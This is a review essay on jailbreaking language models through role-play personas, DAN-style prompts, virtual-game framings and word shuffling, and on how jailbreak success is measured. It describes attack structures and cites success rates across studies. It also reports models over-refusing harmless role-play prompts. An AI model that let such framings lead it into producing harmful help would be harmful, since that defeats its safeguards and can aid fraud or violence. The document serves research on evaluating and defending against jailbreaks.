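# Role-play framing and text shuffling as jailbreaks of language models: the evidence and the defences

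## What the two techniques are and how refusals are measured

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far. Developers train chatbots built on these models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with fraud or weapons. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content its safety training would normally make it refuse. Some jailbreaks use strings of gibberish found by computer search, but the two techniques covered here use ordinary words. Role-play framing places the request inside a fiction, and text shuffling changes the order of the request's words.

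Published success rates for jailbreaks range from almost 0% to almost 100%, and much of that variation comes from how researchers count successes. The counting methods therefore need as much explanation as the techniques.

### How a model learns to refuse

A language model is first pretrained to continue text from an enormous collection, which gives it its command of language and its knowledge, including knowledge that could do harm. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual later steps. The model learns from example answers in supervised fine-tuning, and then people's preferences between answers guide its training in reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers also pay testers to attack the model ("red teaming") and train it further on what the testers find. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues,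 2024) describes the result as a "refusal mechanism", by which the model identifies a request as harmful and declines it.

This training makes the opening words of a refusal very likely after a request that resembles the harmful ones in the training data, but it doesn't give the model an explicit rule. Developers have to test how far the effect carries over to requests that look different.

A model that is very likely to refuse an undisguised harmful request may still answer it if asked many times. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests in their original wording to Llama 2-7B-Chat, a small open model from 2023. With one answer per request, none counted as a success. The team then collected 100 answers to each request, at the default randomness setting of a common software package. A strict judge model found at least one harmful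 answer for half of the requests, and an informal reading by hand put the share at about 42%. They call this "probabilistic suppression" and leave open how much of it is an artefact of sampling, since some of the answers were incoherent. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. At p = 0.01, that is 1% for one attempt and about 60% for 90.

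Later training can also weaken the tendency to refuse. Peng and colleagues cite a demonstration by Qi and others that further fine-tuning makes a model less safe even when the new data are harmless, so refusal does not seem to be a fixed rule. *HarmBench* compared 33 models and found that resistance to jailbreaks was unrelated to size within a family of models but differed greatly between families, which it attributes to training data and procedures. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* argues that direct preference optimization, a widely used procedure that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, has a loss function poorly suited to learning to refuse. Part of its proposed remedy is to train the model to refuse even after it has begun an unsafe answer, which suggests that ordinary training does not produce refusals that hold at every point in an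 answer.

### What the two techniques do to a request

Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attack and defense techniques in large language models*, separate a jailbreak prompt into the harmful question and a reusable template around it. Role-play framing is a template that gives the model a character, a scene or a task within a fiction. For example, a role-play version of "Give me a recipe for lemon cake" might ask the model to be Marta, head baker on an old steamship, and to tell a new apprentice how she makes her lemon cake. The information requested is the same, but the nominal speaker and listener are different.

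Virtual-game framing is role-play framing in which the model is a player who must meet a game's goals. In a harmless example, the model plays a traveller who can leave an inn only by giving the innkeeper a complete recipe for lemon cake. Unlike Marta's ship, the game has a condition for winning, which the model meets by producing the requested content.

Text shuffling alters the request itself by changing the order of its words, as in "cake a lemon me for recipe give". Most people can still work out what the writer wants. Ciphers, misspellings, synonyms and translation are different techniques because they replace the letters or the words. Shuffling keeps every original word, so a filter that looks for single forbidden words would catch a shuffled request as easily as the original.

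All these forms also appear in innocent prompts. Novelists, teachers and game designers ask models to play characters every day, and hurried or non-native writers produce oddly ordered sentences. A developer who blocked these forms would block those users too.

### Two explanations of why training fails

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two ways safety training can fail and used them to design and test attacks on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3. Most later work starts from their account.

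One explanation for why jailbreaks work, which Wei and colleagues call competing objectives, is that a chatbot's training rewards several things at once: continuing text plausibly, following instructions, and staying safe. A prompt can set these against each other, so that a refusal would break a harmless instruction or be a very unlikely continuation of the text so far. Wei and colleagues tested this idea by changing one ingredient of an attack at a time, and found that the content of the instructions mattered, not just their presence. An attack that dictated a compliant-sounding opening for the answer got harmful answers from GPT-4 on 22% of 32 requests, compared with 6% when the opening was a neutral greeting. Another attack, which set style rules that excluded the usual phrases of refusal, succeeded on 25% of requests, but on none when the rules were inverted.

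Role-play fits this explanation well. "Stay in character" is a harmless instruction, and a story in which the baker suddenly talks like a customer-service chatbot is improbable. Wei and colleagues classify the widely shared DAN character as a case of competing objectives. They also argue that a larger model would not remove the conflict, because the conflict is part of the training objective. The published training method for InstructGPT, which they say GPT-4 builds on, penalises the model for drifting too far from its pretrained state even while it learns to be safe.

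They call the other failure mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may be able to read a request in a form that its safety training never covered. Their main example is Base64, a standard way of writing data as strings of letters and digits. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly could not follow requests in Base64. 91% of its answers were unclear and 3% were harmful. GPT-4, the more capable model, could follow them and gave harmful answers to 34%.

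Text shuffling looks like a case of mismatched generalization, though this is an inference, since Wei and colleagues do not list word order among the alterations. If the inference is right, shuffling should work only when the model can recover the meaning of the scrambled sentence but is less likely to refuse it than the original. A model can also be safe from this attack simply because it cannot read the scrambled sentence.

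*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls the pair of explanations a "prominent hypothesis" and considers the reasons for these failures insufficiently understood. Wei and colleagues could not inspect the models' internals and say that their confirmation is indirect. One of their own results also makes the two explanations harder to separate. There was evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude v1.3 specifically against harmful role-play, and role-play attacks that did well on GPT-4 almost always failed on it (one variant worked on 9% of requests, the others on none). The attack that ruled out phrases of refusal still worked on 16%. If role-play succeeded purely because objectives compete, training on more examples of it should not have stopped these attacks so thoroughly. The success of role-play seems to depend also on what the safety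 training covered.

### How an experiment runs

An experiment on either technique needs a set of harmful requests, a plain condition, an altered condition and a judge.

Many studies take their requests from AdvBench, which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. AdvBench is convenient but not very good. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, point out that a language model wrote AdvBench's 520 prompts and that 24 of them ask for instructions for making a bomb, so a method that works on that topic gets credit 24 times. Nguyen and colleagues therefore used a subset of 50 requests without near-duplicates, though with so few, each request accounts for two percentage points of the result.

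HarmBench, the more careful collection, holds 510 harmful behaviours, 400 in text and 110 involving images for multimodal models. Mazeika and colleagues removed requests that many people would make for innocent reasons, and added 100 that come with a specific context, so that a search engine would be of little help. They set aside 410 behaviours as a test set that nobody may use to tune an attack or a defence.

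In the plain condition, the model receives each request unaltered, to establish that it normally refuses. In Wei and colleagues' test, GPT-4 refused 94% of these requests and Claude v1.3 refused all of them. In the altered condition, the model receives the same requests inside a role-play or with their words shuffled. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which the judge rates the answer as harmful compliance, meaning that it gives the harmful help requested.

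Everything else should stay the same between the two conditions, but often something differs, usually the number of attempts. Many studies count a request as a success if any one of several answers passes, and the repeated sampling of Llama 2 showed that extra attempts raise the success rate even without a jailbreak. Nguyen and colleagues showed that changing the number of attempts can reverse the ranking of two attacks. On a small open model called Vicuna, an attack built on nested fictional scenes scored 32% with one answer per request, against 64% for a method that repeatedly reworded the request through five parallel searches. When they allowed the fiction five answers and cut the rewording to a single search, the fiction scored 66% and the rewording 16%. Mazeika and colleagues found that the permitted length of the answer could also change success rates, by up to 30% under the word-matching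 judges of earlier work, so HarmBench fixes it at 512 tokens.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many claims about which attack is stronger or which system is safer rest on "apples-to-oranges" comparisons. Comparing one paper's success rate with another's usually has this problem.

### Fewer refusals, or more harm?

The simplest judge searches the answer for phrases such as "I cannot" and counts the attack as a success if it finds none. This measures how often the model refuses, but the result is reported as the attack's success rate. The invented figures below show the difference between the two rates for two models that each receive the same 100 harmful requests.

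| Condition | Refused | Gave the harmful help | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests, either model | 96 | 1 | 3 |
| Altered requests, model A | 30 | 62 | 8 |
| Altered requests, model B | 30 | 4 | 66 |

Refusals fall from 96 to 30 in both models, so counting refusals with a phrase list would give a success rate of 70% for each. Model A has a serious weakness, but Model B mostly misread the request, answered a different question, or played its character at length without saying anything useful.

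Real results can look like model B's. Wei and colleagues sorted answers by hand into refusals, on-topic answers to the harmful request, and unclear cases. When they wrote the requests in a simple letter-substitution cipher, Claude v1.3's refusals dropped from 100% to 6%, but only 3% of its answers were harmful and the other 91% were unclear. Nguyen and colleagues found the same pattern with requests translated into less common languages. Of 50 final answers from Vicuna, 31 only translated the request back into English.

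Souly and colleagues give a more general reason to expect a gap. They gave 37 kinds of jailbreak prompt to Dolphin, a model trained not to refuse, so any difference between its answers had to be one of quality. They also wrapped harmless multiple-choice questions in the same jailbreaks and gave them to GPT-4o. In both tests, the jailbreaks that were best at preventing refusals in ordinary models tended to produce worse answers. Shuffling seems likely to have this effect too, since it makes the request harder to read.

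Better judges read the whole answer, but they do not all ask the same question of it. HarmBench uses a fine-tuned Llama 2 model that counts an answer as a success if the tested model clearly tried to do what the request asked, so computer code that does not run still counts. Mazeika and colleagues chose this on purpose, to keep a model's skill apart from its safety. StrongREJECT, the benchmark of Souly and colleagues, asks how useful the answer would be. A judge model marks whether the answer is a refusal (1 or 0) and how specific and convincing it is (each on a scale that runs from 0 to 1 after conversion), and combines the marks as

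score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2.

A fluent answer full of nonsense can thus count as a successful jailbreak in HarmBench and score close to zero in StrongREJECT. HarmBench's criterion suits the question of whether safety training held, while StrongREJECT comes closer to measuring whether anyone obtained harmful help.

Souly and colleagues compared several judges with human ratings of 1,361 answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, phrase matching overstated success by 0.48 on average, and it tended to rank attacks in the wrong order (rank correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking). The HarmBench and StrongREJECT judges were both within about 0.02 of the human average and ranked attacks much as people did.

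A judge model that does well on one set of answers can do badly on the next. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested judge models against human labels and found that they became less reliable when the attack or the tested model changed, and every study of a new jailbreak changes the attack. *The Great Pretender* (2026), summarising work by Schwinn and colleagues, reports that judge models do only slightly better than a coin toss on average in this kind of evaluation. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), judges agreed only moderately with one another about individual answers.

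Attacks that use fiction seem hard to score. Across three small models, the attack with nested fictional scenes succeeded on 66% of requests when scored by phrase matching, 37.3% when scored by a judge model following StrongREJECT's instructions, and 0% when scored by a classifier built from human preferences between answers. Nguyen and colleagues had no independent human labels to check these scores against, and they mention sensitivity to narrative as one possible cause of the disagreement. A success rate for a role-play attack therefore means little unless it is reported with the scoring method and, preferably, a sample of answers that people have checked.

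### Refusing too much

A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, and so does one that refuses every request containing a character's name. Any test of a defence therefore needs to count over-refusals, which are refusals of harmless requests. These harmless requests should take the same forms as the attacks, so the test should include the role-play request about Marta's cake and the shuffled recipe as well as the plain recipe. A test that used only plainly worded questions would miss the harmless role-play requests that a defence against role-play wrongly refuses.

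Claude v1.3 resisted role-play attacks well, but it also refused a harmless control prompt inside the same role-play frames. This suggests that the model had partly learned to refuse the frame itself, though one control prompt is too few to estimate a rate.

Harmless controls also help show whether a model can understand text that is hard to read. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave almost no harmful answers to requests in Base64, but it also failed on the harmless control in Base64, so Wei and colleagues concluded that it could not understand the input. Without the control, the low rate of harmful answers could have been mistaken for a result of good safety training.

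## Character prompts from DAN to 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and early in 2023 its users began to share a prompt that asked it to play a character called DAN. The name stands for "do anything now", and the character supposedly has none of the restrictions that OpenAI built into ChatGPT. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) traced how DAN and similar prompts spread and then tested them on six models.

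The earliest DAN prompt that researchers found was posted on 8 January 2023 in a Reddit forum for exchanging ChatGPT prompts. About a month later, variants appeared in other Reddit forums and on Discord, a chat service whose groups can require an invitation. Some Discord users asked others not to repost their jailbreaks in public, to avoid detection. From September 2023, most new jailbreak prompts appeared on websites such as FlowGPT, where people share prompts.

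Shen and colleagues collected 15,140 prompts from 14 sources, covering December 2022 to December 2023. Users of those sites had marked 1,405 of the prompts as jailbreaks. Most of the people who posted jailbreaks seem to have been amateurs. Of the 803 accounts that did so, 79% posted only once, though 28 kept producing them for more than 100 days.

The team sorted the jailbreaks into 131 groups by similarity of wording. The DAN group was the earliest and spread most widely, but it stopped spreading after October 2023, possibly because developers kept patching their models against it. Some versions of DAN gave the model points to win or lose, an early technique similar to virtual-game framing. Other groups used a second character who contradicts ChatGPT's normal answer, a fictional world, or a fake developer mode. Because the collection covers more than role-play, its success rates combine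 character prompts with other techniques.

When Shen and colleagues mapped all the prompts by meaning, most of the jailbreaks lay close to ordinary prompts that ask ChatGPT to play a character in a game or story. A filter based on general meaning would have trouble separating the two.

### What the forum prompts achieved in 2023

The team combined five prompts from each of the 11 largest groups with 390 questions on 13 subjects that OpenAI's usage policy restricted. They tested every combination five times on each of six models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2 and three small open models (ChatGLM, Dolly and Vicuna). A response counted as a success if it answered the question, but not if it only described the subject in general terms.

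With a jailbreak, GPT-3.5 answered 68.5% of the time on average, and the most effective prompt reached 99.8%. GPT-4's figures were almost identical. But GPT-3.5 answered 41.0% of the same questions without a jailbreak, because the restricted subjects included political lobbying, legal opinions and financial advice, which the models mostly discussed freely. On lobbying, the jailbreaks lowered GPT-3.5's answer rate from 96.7% to 89.6%. In one case, the model refused to write campaign e-mails, saying that its character had a different purpose.

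The effect is clearer on subjects where GPT-3.5 normally refused. Its rate of answering rose from 0.7% to 63.2% for questions about fraud, and from 5.3% to 51.7% for illegal activity. Dolly, which rarely refused even without the prompts, went from 85.7% to 87.0% over all subjects. An average over all 13 subjects and six models would therefore be a poor measure of how far the prompts weakened safety training.

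These results were out of date within the year. On the version of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI released in November 2023, the average success rate for the same prompts fell to 10.3%, and the best prompt reached 47.7%. The rate for plain questions stayed at about 41%, so on average the jailbreak prompts now made an answer less likely. Shen and colleagues also put harmless questions, such as a simple sum, inside prompts that had stopped working, and the model refused those too. They suspect that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard. The prompt around the question triggered these refusals, much as a role-play frame had led Claude v1.3 to refuse a harmless control. The prompt's exact wording also mattered a lot, since automatic rewording brought the best prompt's success rate back up to 85.7%.

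### A different character for each subject

DAN uses the same character for every request. In *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation*, Shah, Feuillade–Montixi and colleagues (2023) instead chose a character who would plausibly go along with each kind of request. They estimated that writing such prompts by hand took one to four hours per success, so they had GPT-4 invent the characters and write the prompts.

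They chose 43 subjects that developers' policies prohibit and wrote one question for each. GPT-4, Claude 2 and Vicuna-33B, an open model, then answered each question 45 times in character and 20 times without a character. The share of harmful answers rose from 0.23% to 42.48% for GPT-4, from 1.40% to 61.03% for Claude 2 and from 0.23% to 35.92% for Vicuna. (One sentence in the paper swaps the last two models, but the table and the abstract agree on this order.)

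Shah and colleagues describe the result for GPT-4 as a 185-fold increase. The baseline of 0.23% is only two of 860 plain answers, so one more would have cut the ratio by a third and one fewer would have doubled it. The rise of 42 percentage points is more reliable.

It is also unclear how much of this rise came from overcoming refusals. The paper's sample questions are harmless as worded. One asks the model to describe the roles of men and women in society, which any chatbot will do. In character, GPT-4 answered that women belong at home. If the other questions are like this, the low rate without a character mostly reflects ordinary answers rather than refusals. The highest rates were for promoting xenophobia (96.3%), disinformation campaigns (83.0%) and sexism (80.7%), where a change of opinion and tone is enough to make an answer harmful. A person who adjusted the prompts and continued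 the conversation also got instructions for making drugs and a bomb, but Shah and colleagues give these only as examples and report no success rate for them.

GPT-4 again judged each answer, using a short prompt called PICT that requires a yes or no on whether the text contains a given kind of harmful content. Shah and colleagues compared its verdicts with their own labels for 300 answers. When GPT-4 called an answer harmful, it was right 91% of the time, but it missed about a third of the harmful answers, so they consider their rates a lower bound.

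### Were the answers of any use?

Souly and colleagues reached a different verdict on the same judging prompt. Compared with human ratings, PICT overstated the success of jailbreaks by 0.23 on the 0-to-1 scale. Both findings can be right, because Shah and colleagues asked people whether an answer contained harmful content, while Souly and colleagues asked how useful it was. A bigoted speech clearly contains harmful content but may include nothing that helps with a request for specific information. Shah's 42% is therefore probably too low as a count of answers with harmful content, and it can't be used to estimate how often GPT-4 gave useful help with harmful requests.

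Character prompts make this kind of error more likely because they encourage a model to sound compliant. Souly and colleagues give an example in which a model responds to a harmful request with gloating laughter, says it will gladly help, and then only repeats the words of the question as a list. Two other automatic judges scored this answer as a complete jailbreak, while StrongREJECT scored it zero.

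Souly and colleagues also used the stricter score to test their set of 37 published jailbreaks on GPT-4o and two other safety-trained models, with 313 requests. The requests were for specific facts that a reader can check, and all the major models of the time refused them when asked plainly. Most of the jailbreaks did poorly, usually much worse than in the papers that introduced them. On GPT-4o only two of the 37 averaged above 0.5, and the best results came from methods in which a second language model rewrites each request, rather than from fixed prompts of the kind people copied from forums.

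In the same experiment, an attacker who tried all 37 methods on each request to GPT-4o and kept the best answer would score 0.95 on average, so the results don't show that GPT-4o is safe. A method that fails on most requests can still add to the total risk if it works on a few where all the others fail.

Test developers still maintain StrongREJECT, and the version for Inspect, a software framework for testing models, was updated in February 2026. Its documentation, *StrongREJECT*, gives a scoring range of 0 to 5, while the original paper uses 0 to 1. A score of 0.9 can therefore mean that a jailbreak succeeded almost completely or very little, depending on the scale.

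### Refusals fell, but harmful answers hardly rose

*Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest evidence that, with character prompts, there is a gap between how often models refuse and how harmful their answers are. Its program starts with descriptions of people in novels and films, has a language model combine and reword them, and keeps the descriptions that lead to the fewest refusals. Unlike Shah's characters, the resulting personas are unrelated to the subject of any particular request.

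Zhang and colleagues measured refusals with a classifier and had GPT-4o-mini separately judge whether each answer contained harmful content. They used AdvBench's 520 requests and 1,200 from the TrustLLM benchmark. The TrustLLM requests already contain other kinds of jailbreaks.

| Model and requests | Refused, without persona | Refused, with persona | Harmful, without persona | Harmful, with persona |
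|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, AdvBench | 99.2% | 0.8% | 3.7% | 4.4% |
| GPT-4o, TrustLLM | 90.9% | 2.2% | 25.7% | 33.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini, AdvBench | 98.7% | 1.3% | 4.8% | 5.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, TrustLLM | 84.8% | 3.4% | 22.5% | 28.8% |

With the persona, GPT-4o refused almost none of the 520 AdvBench requests, but it gave only about four more harmful answers than without it. It evidently stayed in character and deflected the requests without refusing outright.

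In the table, GPT-4o refused 99.2% of the plain AdvBench requests, yet 3.7% of its answers were harmful. These figures add up to more than 100%, so at least 15 answers must have counted as both. Zhang and colleagues found answers that open with a refusal and then give the harmful content anyway, though errors by either judge could also contribute. The overlap is larger than the rise of four answers that the persona produced, so on these requests the rise is too small to interpret.

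The persona made more difference when combined with another attack. A method that rewrites requests in persuasive language got harmful answers from GPT-4o on 54.6% of AdvBench requests by itself and on 71.2% with the persona. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the persona weakens the model's tendency to refuse, and that the persuasive wording then draws out the harmful content. However, the average harmfulness of the answers, which the judge rated from 1 to 5, fell from 3.30 to 3.14 when the persona was added.

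A persona alone can lead a model to give harmful answers. The program had been selecting personas for fewer refusals. When Zhang and colleagues selected for harmful answers instead, their best persona for GPT-4o-mini drew harmful answers to 45.1% of the TrustLLM requests, compared with 28.8% for the earlier persona, although the model refused more often (23.7% against 3.4%). A developer who looks for dangerous personas by watching the refusal rate could therefore miss the more harmful of these two.

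The choice of character and request probably also explains part of the gap between Zhang's 4.4% and Shah's 42%. Shah and colleagues matched each character to its subject and asked questions that looked innocent, while Zhang and colleagues put the same general-purpose persona before openly harmful requests. The two studies also used different models and judges, so it is impossible to say how much each difference contributed.

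The personas' effect varied across models not used in the search. One persona cut refusals on AdvBench from 99.6% to 24.6% for Qwen2.5-14B, but only to 87.5% for Llama 3.1-8B. Zhang and colleagues also tested a simple defence, an instruction telling the model not to take on a bad persona easily. With it, refusals on AdvBench recovered from 0.8% to 48.5% for GPT-4o, but only from 1.3% to 5.0% for GPT-4o-mini. They reported only refusals for this test, so it is unclear whether the instruction prevented any harmful answers.

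### How the models of 2026 fare

System cards, the reports developers publish about a model's tests, do not necessarily treat character prompts as a separate category. Anthropic divides the safeguard tests in the card for one of its Claude models into single requests, ambiguous requests, longer conversations, child safety and bias, so any results for character prompts would have to come under one of those headings.

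*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), an independent study, tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 with 7,826 harmful requests. One part of the test used six fixed disguises, including a DAN-style role-play, an encoding and a cipher. Out of 46,956 disguised requests to each model, Franco confirmed 80 harmful answers from Opus 4.8 (0.17%) and 17 from Fable 5 (0.04%).

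These figures pool all six disguises, each of which accounts for a sixth of the attempts. Even if every harmful answer had come from the DAN-style role-play, its success rate would be 1.0% on Opus 4.8 and 0.2% on Fable 5, so the fixed prompt is close to useless against these two models. Franco did not run the fixed disguises on the newer Fable 5.1.

In another part of the study, an attacking model rewrites each request once, using persuasive strategies such as role-play, an appeal to authority or a hypothetical case. This succeeded on 3.00% of requests for Opus 4.8, 0.42% for Fable 5 and 7.63% for Fable 5.1. The rate was highest for Fable 5.1, the newest of the three, but a different attacking model wrote its prompts, which weakens the comparison. Methods that search for a working prompt by using the target's answers had the highest success rates on all three models, with a maximum of 8.75%.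 New prompts tailored to the request succeed more often than templates that developers have had years to study.

Franco took more care over judging than most of the earlier studies. One model flagged apparent successes during the attacks, and five judge models from different companies then reviewed them. An answer counted as a success only if at least four of the five rated it harmful. The panel upheld between 15.5% and 93.8% of the flagged answers, depending on the attack and the target. At the lower end, counting every flagged answer would have given more than six times as many successes. The panel members also differed widely. On the same 6,840 answers, GPT-6 Astra Pro rated 66.5% harmful and Gemini 3.8 Flash only 20.0%, so the choice of judge can still change a success rate by a factor of three, even though judges have become far more capable since 2023.

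An attacker has more opportunity to develop a character prompt in a conversation than in a single message. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models for Cisco, which sells security products. The models included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the attacker could adapt over several turns. Role-play had the highest success rate of the five strategies compared, at 29.89% of attacks across all models. A strategy called Crescendo had the lowest, at 20.04%.

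Models varied widely around that average. Within every strategy, the most and least exposed models were at least 79 percentage points apart, so 29.89% describes hardly any individual model. Across all strategies, attacks in conversation succeeded 11.16% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5, 24.68% on GPT-5.4 and 73.35% on Gemini 3 Pro. For single messages, the rates were 2.19%, 2.74% and 18.10%. Three Amazon models showed the opposite pattern, resisting attacks in conversation better than single-message attacks. On xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, attacks in conversation succeeded 88.30% of the time with reasoning mode off and 43.47% with it on.

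Conley and Chang's rates are not estimates of what ordinary users would encounter, because they selected prompts partly for difficulty and tested the models without the filters that a finished product may have. They also took the success labels from Cisco's own testing process without judging the answers again, which is a serious concern given Franco's experience with flagged answers. On the other hand, they counted individual attacks, and an average conversation contained about five, so the share of conversations with at least one success could be higher than these rates. Neither they nor Franco tested GPT-6 Astra as a target, so the two studies don't show how well it resists character prompts.

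## Virtual games with the model as player

A virtual game prompt gives the model a goal as well as a character to play. It sets rules for what counts as reaching the goal and usually adds a penalty for failure, such as lost points or a rival pulling ahead.

This could matter because a model can stay in character without providing the requested information. Marta the baker might say that her recipe is a family secret, and the scene would go on. GPT-4o seems to have deflected requests in a similar way under Zhang and colleagues' persona. The traveller who must produce a recipe to leave the inn can't do this, because a vague answer and a refusal both lose the game. If competing objectives explain why role-play works, a game should push the model towards a complete answer as well as away from a refusal.

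Three papers from 2025 and 2026 report high success rates for attacks that include a game. Each attack combines the game with other techniques, so isolating the game's contribution takes some work.

### Missions in a list of tasks

Saiem, Shanto and colleagues (2025), in *SequentialBreak*, placed a harmful request in a list of harmless ones and sent the whole list as a single message. They tried three kinds of list, with two versions of each: a set of questions, an unfinished dialogue between two characters, and a multi-level game in which the model is the player and carries out missions.

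They tested all six versions with 100 harmful requests on GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and four small open models, allowing one attempt per request. Two judge models, GPT-4o and Llama 3-70B, scored the responses. The judges received only the part of each response that dealt with the harmful request, so the harmless answers around it could not affect the score.

Making the model a player gave no visible advantage over a plain list of questions. With GPT-4o as both target and judge, the two games succeeded on 90% and 96% of requests, the question lists on 90% and 98%, and the dialogues on 99% and 84%. Averaged over all six target models, the success rates were about 92% for the question lists, 88% for the games and 85% for the dialogues.

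The exact wording often mattered more than the kind of list. With GPT-4o as the judge, one game succeeded on 34% of requests to Vicuna and the other on 100%. There was also a large gap between the two dialogues on Llama 3-8B, at 99% and 35%. Vicuna's lower rate fell to 16% when Llama 3-70B was the judge.

All three formats hide the harmful request among harmless tasks, which may account for most of their success. A game might help more with a request that stands alone. Saiem and colleagues believe that the harmless tasks draw the model's attention away from the harmful one, but they leave the study of the model's internal states to future work. They also have yet to compare their judges with human ratings.

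The games did differ from the other lists in one test of defences. The defence SmoothLLM makes several copies of a prompt, changes a few characters at random in each and combines the model's answers. On Llama 3, it flagged 19 of the game prompts but only two of the question lists and three of the dialogues. Saiem and colleagues tried only one version of each format here, so the difference may again come from the wording.

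### A prisoner's dilemma without the dilemma

*To Survive, I Must Defect* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) takes its games from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Its main example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two arrested partners must each choose to stay silent or talk. In the usual version, each prisoner does better by talking, whatever the other does, but both are worse off if both talk than if both stay silent.

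Sun and colleagues changed the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma so that two prisoners who talk do better than two who stay silent. This removes the dilemma, because talking is now best for each player and for the pair. A player's payoff also rises with the detail they disclose. The target model plays both prisoners, while a second language model questions them for up to five rounds and adapts to their answers.

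To explain why this should work, the paper treats a model as if it chose answers according to their value, with more valuable answers being more likely. Normally, a safe answer to a harmful request has the higher value. The game adds a payoff that the model weighs against safety, with a weight λ for how much the game counts. The risky answer becomes the more likely one when

λ × (game payoff gained by the risky answer) > (safety value lost by it).

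Sun and colleagues call this a "template-over-safety flip" and present it as a conjecture. It is a mathematical version of competing objectives. Their experiments test it only weakly, because they did not measure λ or the two values separately. They can always infer values from how often a model gives each answer, so almost any change in its behaviour could be described as a change in those values. A high success rate fits the conjecture but also fits other explanations.

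The success rates were high. GPT-4o judged the answers under two different sets of instructions, and only the top mark on each scale counted as a success.

| Target model | AdvBench (520 requests) | StrongREJECT (313 requests) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.6% / 99.0% | 94.9% / 96.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.4% / 99.6% | 97.1% / 99.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 72.5% / 73.9% | 57.5% / 61.7% |

The paper's headline rate of more than 95% on GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 is therefore a fair summary, although one figure is just below 95%. Sun and colleagues used StrongREJECT's requests but not its scoring method, so their rates are not comparable with the StrongREJECT scores that Souly and colleagues reported.

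Both sets of judging instructions rejected Claude's answers to 129 AdvBench requests, and 128 of those answers were outright refusals. The other six models together had only 32 answers rejected by both sets, 29 of which lacked detail but were not refusals.

For comparison, a DAN prompt from the 2023 forums got no harmful answers to the AdvBench requests from GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though it still succeeded on more than 60% of them with Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. The comparison is biased towards the game, because DAN is a fixed text that developers have long known about, while the game used a second model that could adapt its questions.

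Outside the main experiment, Sun and colleagues tested the attack on three popular open models each month from January to September 2025, and the average success rate stayed above 86%. They also report success on three consumer products, including the DeepSeek website, but made only three attempts on each. Guard models that screen prompts detected the attack well, in some cases every time, until the team began altering the words that revealed it.

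### A contest with scrambled images

*GAMBIT* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on multimodal models. The attack cuts the image from a harmful request into squares, rearranges them, and casts the model as a contestant who is losing a knowledge competition. If an attempt fails, a second model rewrites the prompt's role, situation and tone, up to five times.

The tests used 750 pairs of images and instructions from the HADES benchmark, spread evenly over violence, finance, privacy, self-harm and animals. A request counted as a success if any of five attempts produced an answer that the guard model Llama Guard 3 labelled unsafe. Success rates were 85.9% for GPT-4o, 92.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 31.3% for OpenAI's o4-mini.

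Llama Guard 3 was the only judge, a weakness that Hu and colleagues acknowledge. Sun and colleagues had used it as a third judge and found that it sometimes labels meaningless text unsafe. When they tested a cipher attack on Llama 3.1, Llama Guard 3 classed all 50 requests as successful, while GPT-4o classed none as successful under either set of instructions. They therefore treated Llama Guard 3's figures as an upper limit. The same caution seems right for GAMBIT, since a scrambled image may also lead to confused answers.

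Hu and colleagues explain the attack as a kind of overload. In their model, a language model has a fixed budget of resources R_total, the puzzle and the game use up R_task, and the chance of a safe answer is

P(safe) = σ(R_total − R_task − τ),

where τ is the minimum needed for safety and σ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. They say that this is only meant to capture trends. But even the trends in their own results don't fit it very well.

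Three of the four models that reason at length before answering had attack success rates of 89% to 92%, close to the 86% to 91% of the four other models. The fourth, o4-mini, was the most resistant of all eight. These results give little support to the expectation that reasoning models are more vulnerable because they become absorbed in the game. When Hu and colleagues hid a keyword that GPT-4o had to recover, success fell from 88.0% to 75.3% on self-harm and from 64.7% to 42.0% on animals, although a harder puzzle was expected to help the attack. They suggest that the extra puzzle may have made the instruction harder to follow.

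### How much does the game add?

Both papers include an ablation, an experiment that here adds the parts of an attack one at a time to measure what each contributes. The table gives the success rate after each addition. The rates for Sun and colleagues come from the first of their two sets of judging instructions.

| Experiment | Plain request | With first addition | With game added | With adapting attacker added |
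|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini, 50 requests | 4% | 60% (role-play) | 84% | 100% |
| Hu and colleagues, GPT-4o, self-harm | 0% | 40.7% (scrambled image) | 69.3% | 88.0% |
| Hu and colleagues, GPT-4o, animals | 0% | 14.7% (scrambled image) | 37.3% | 64.7% |

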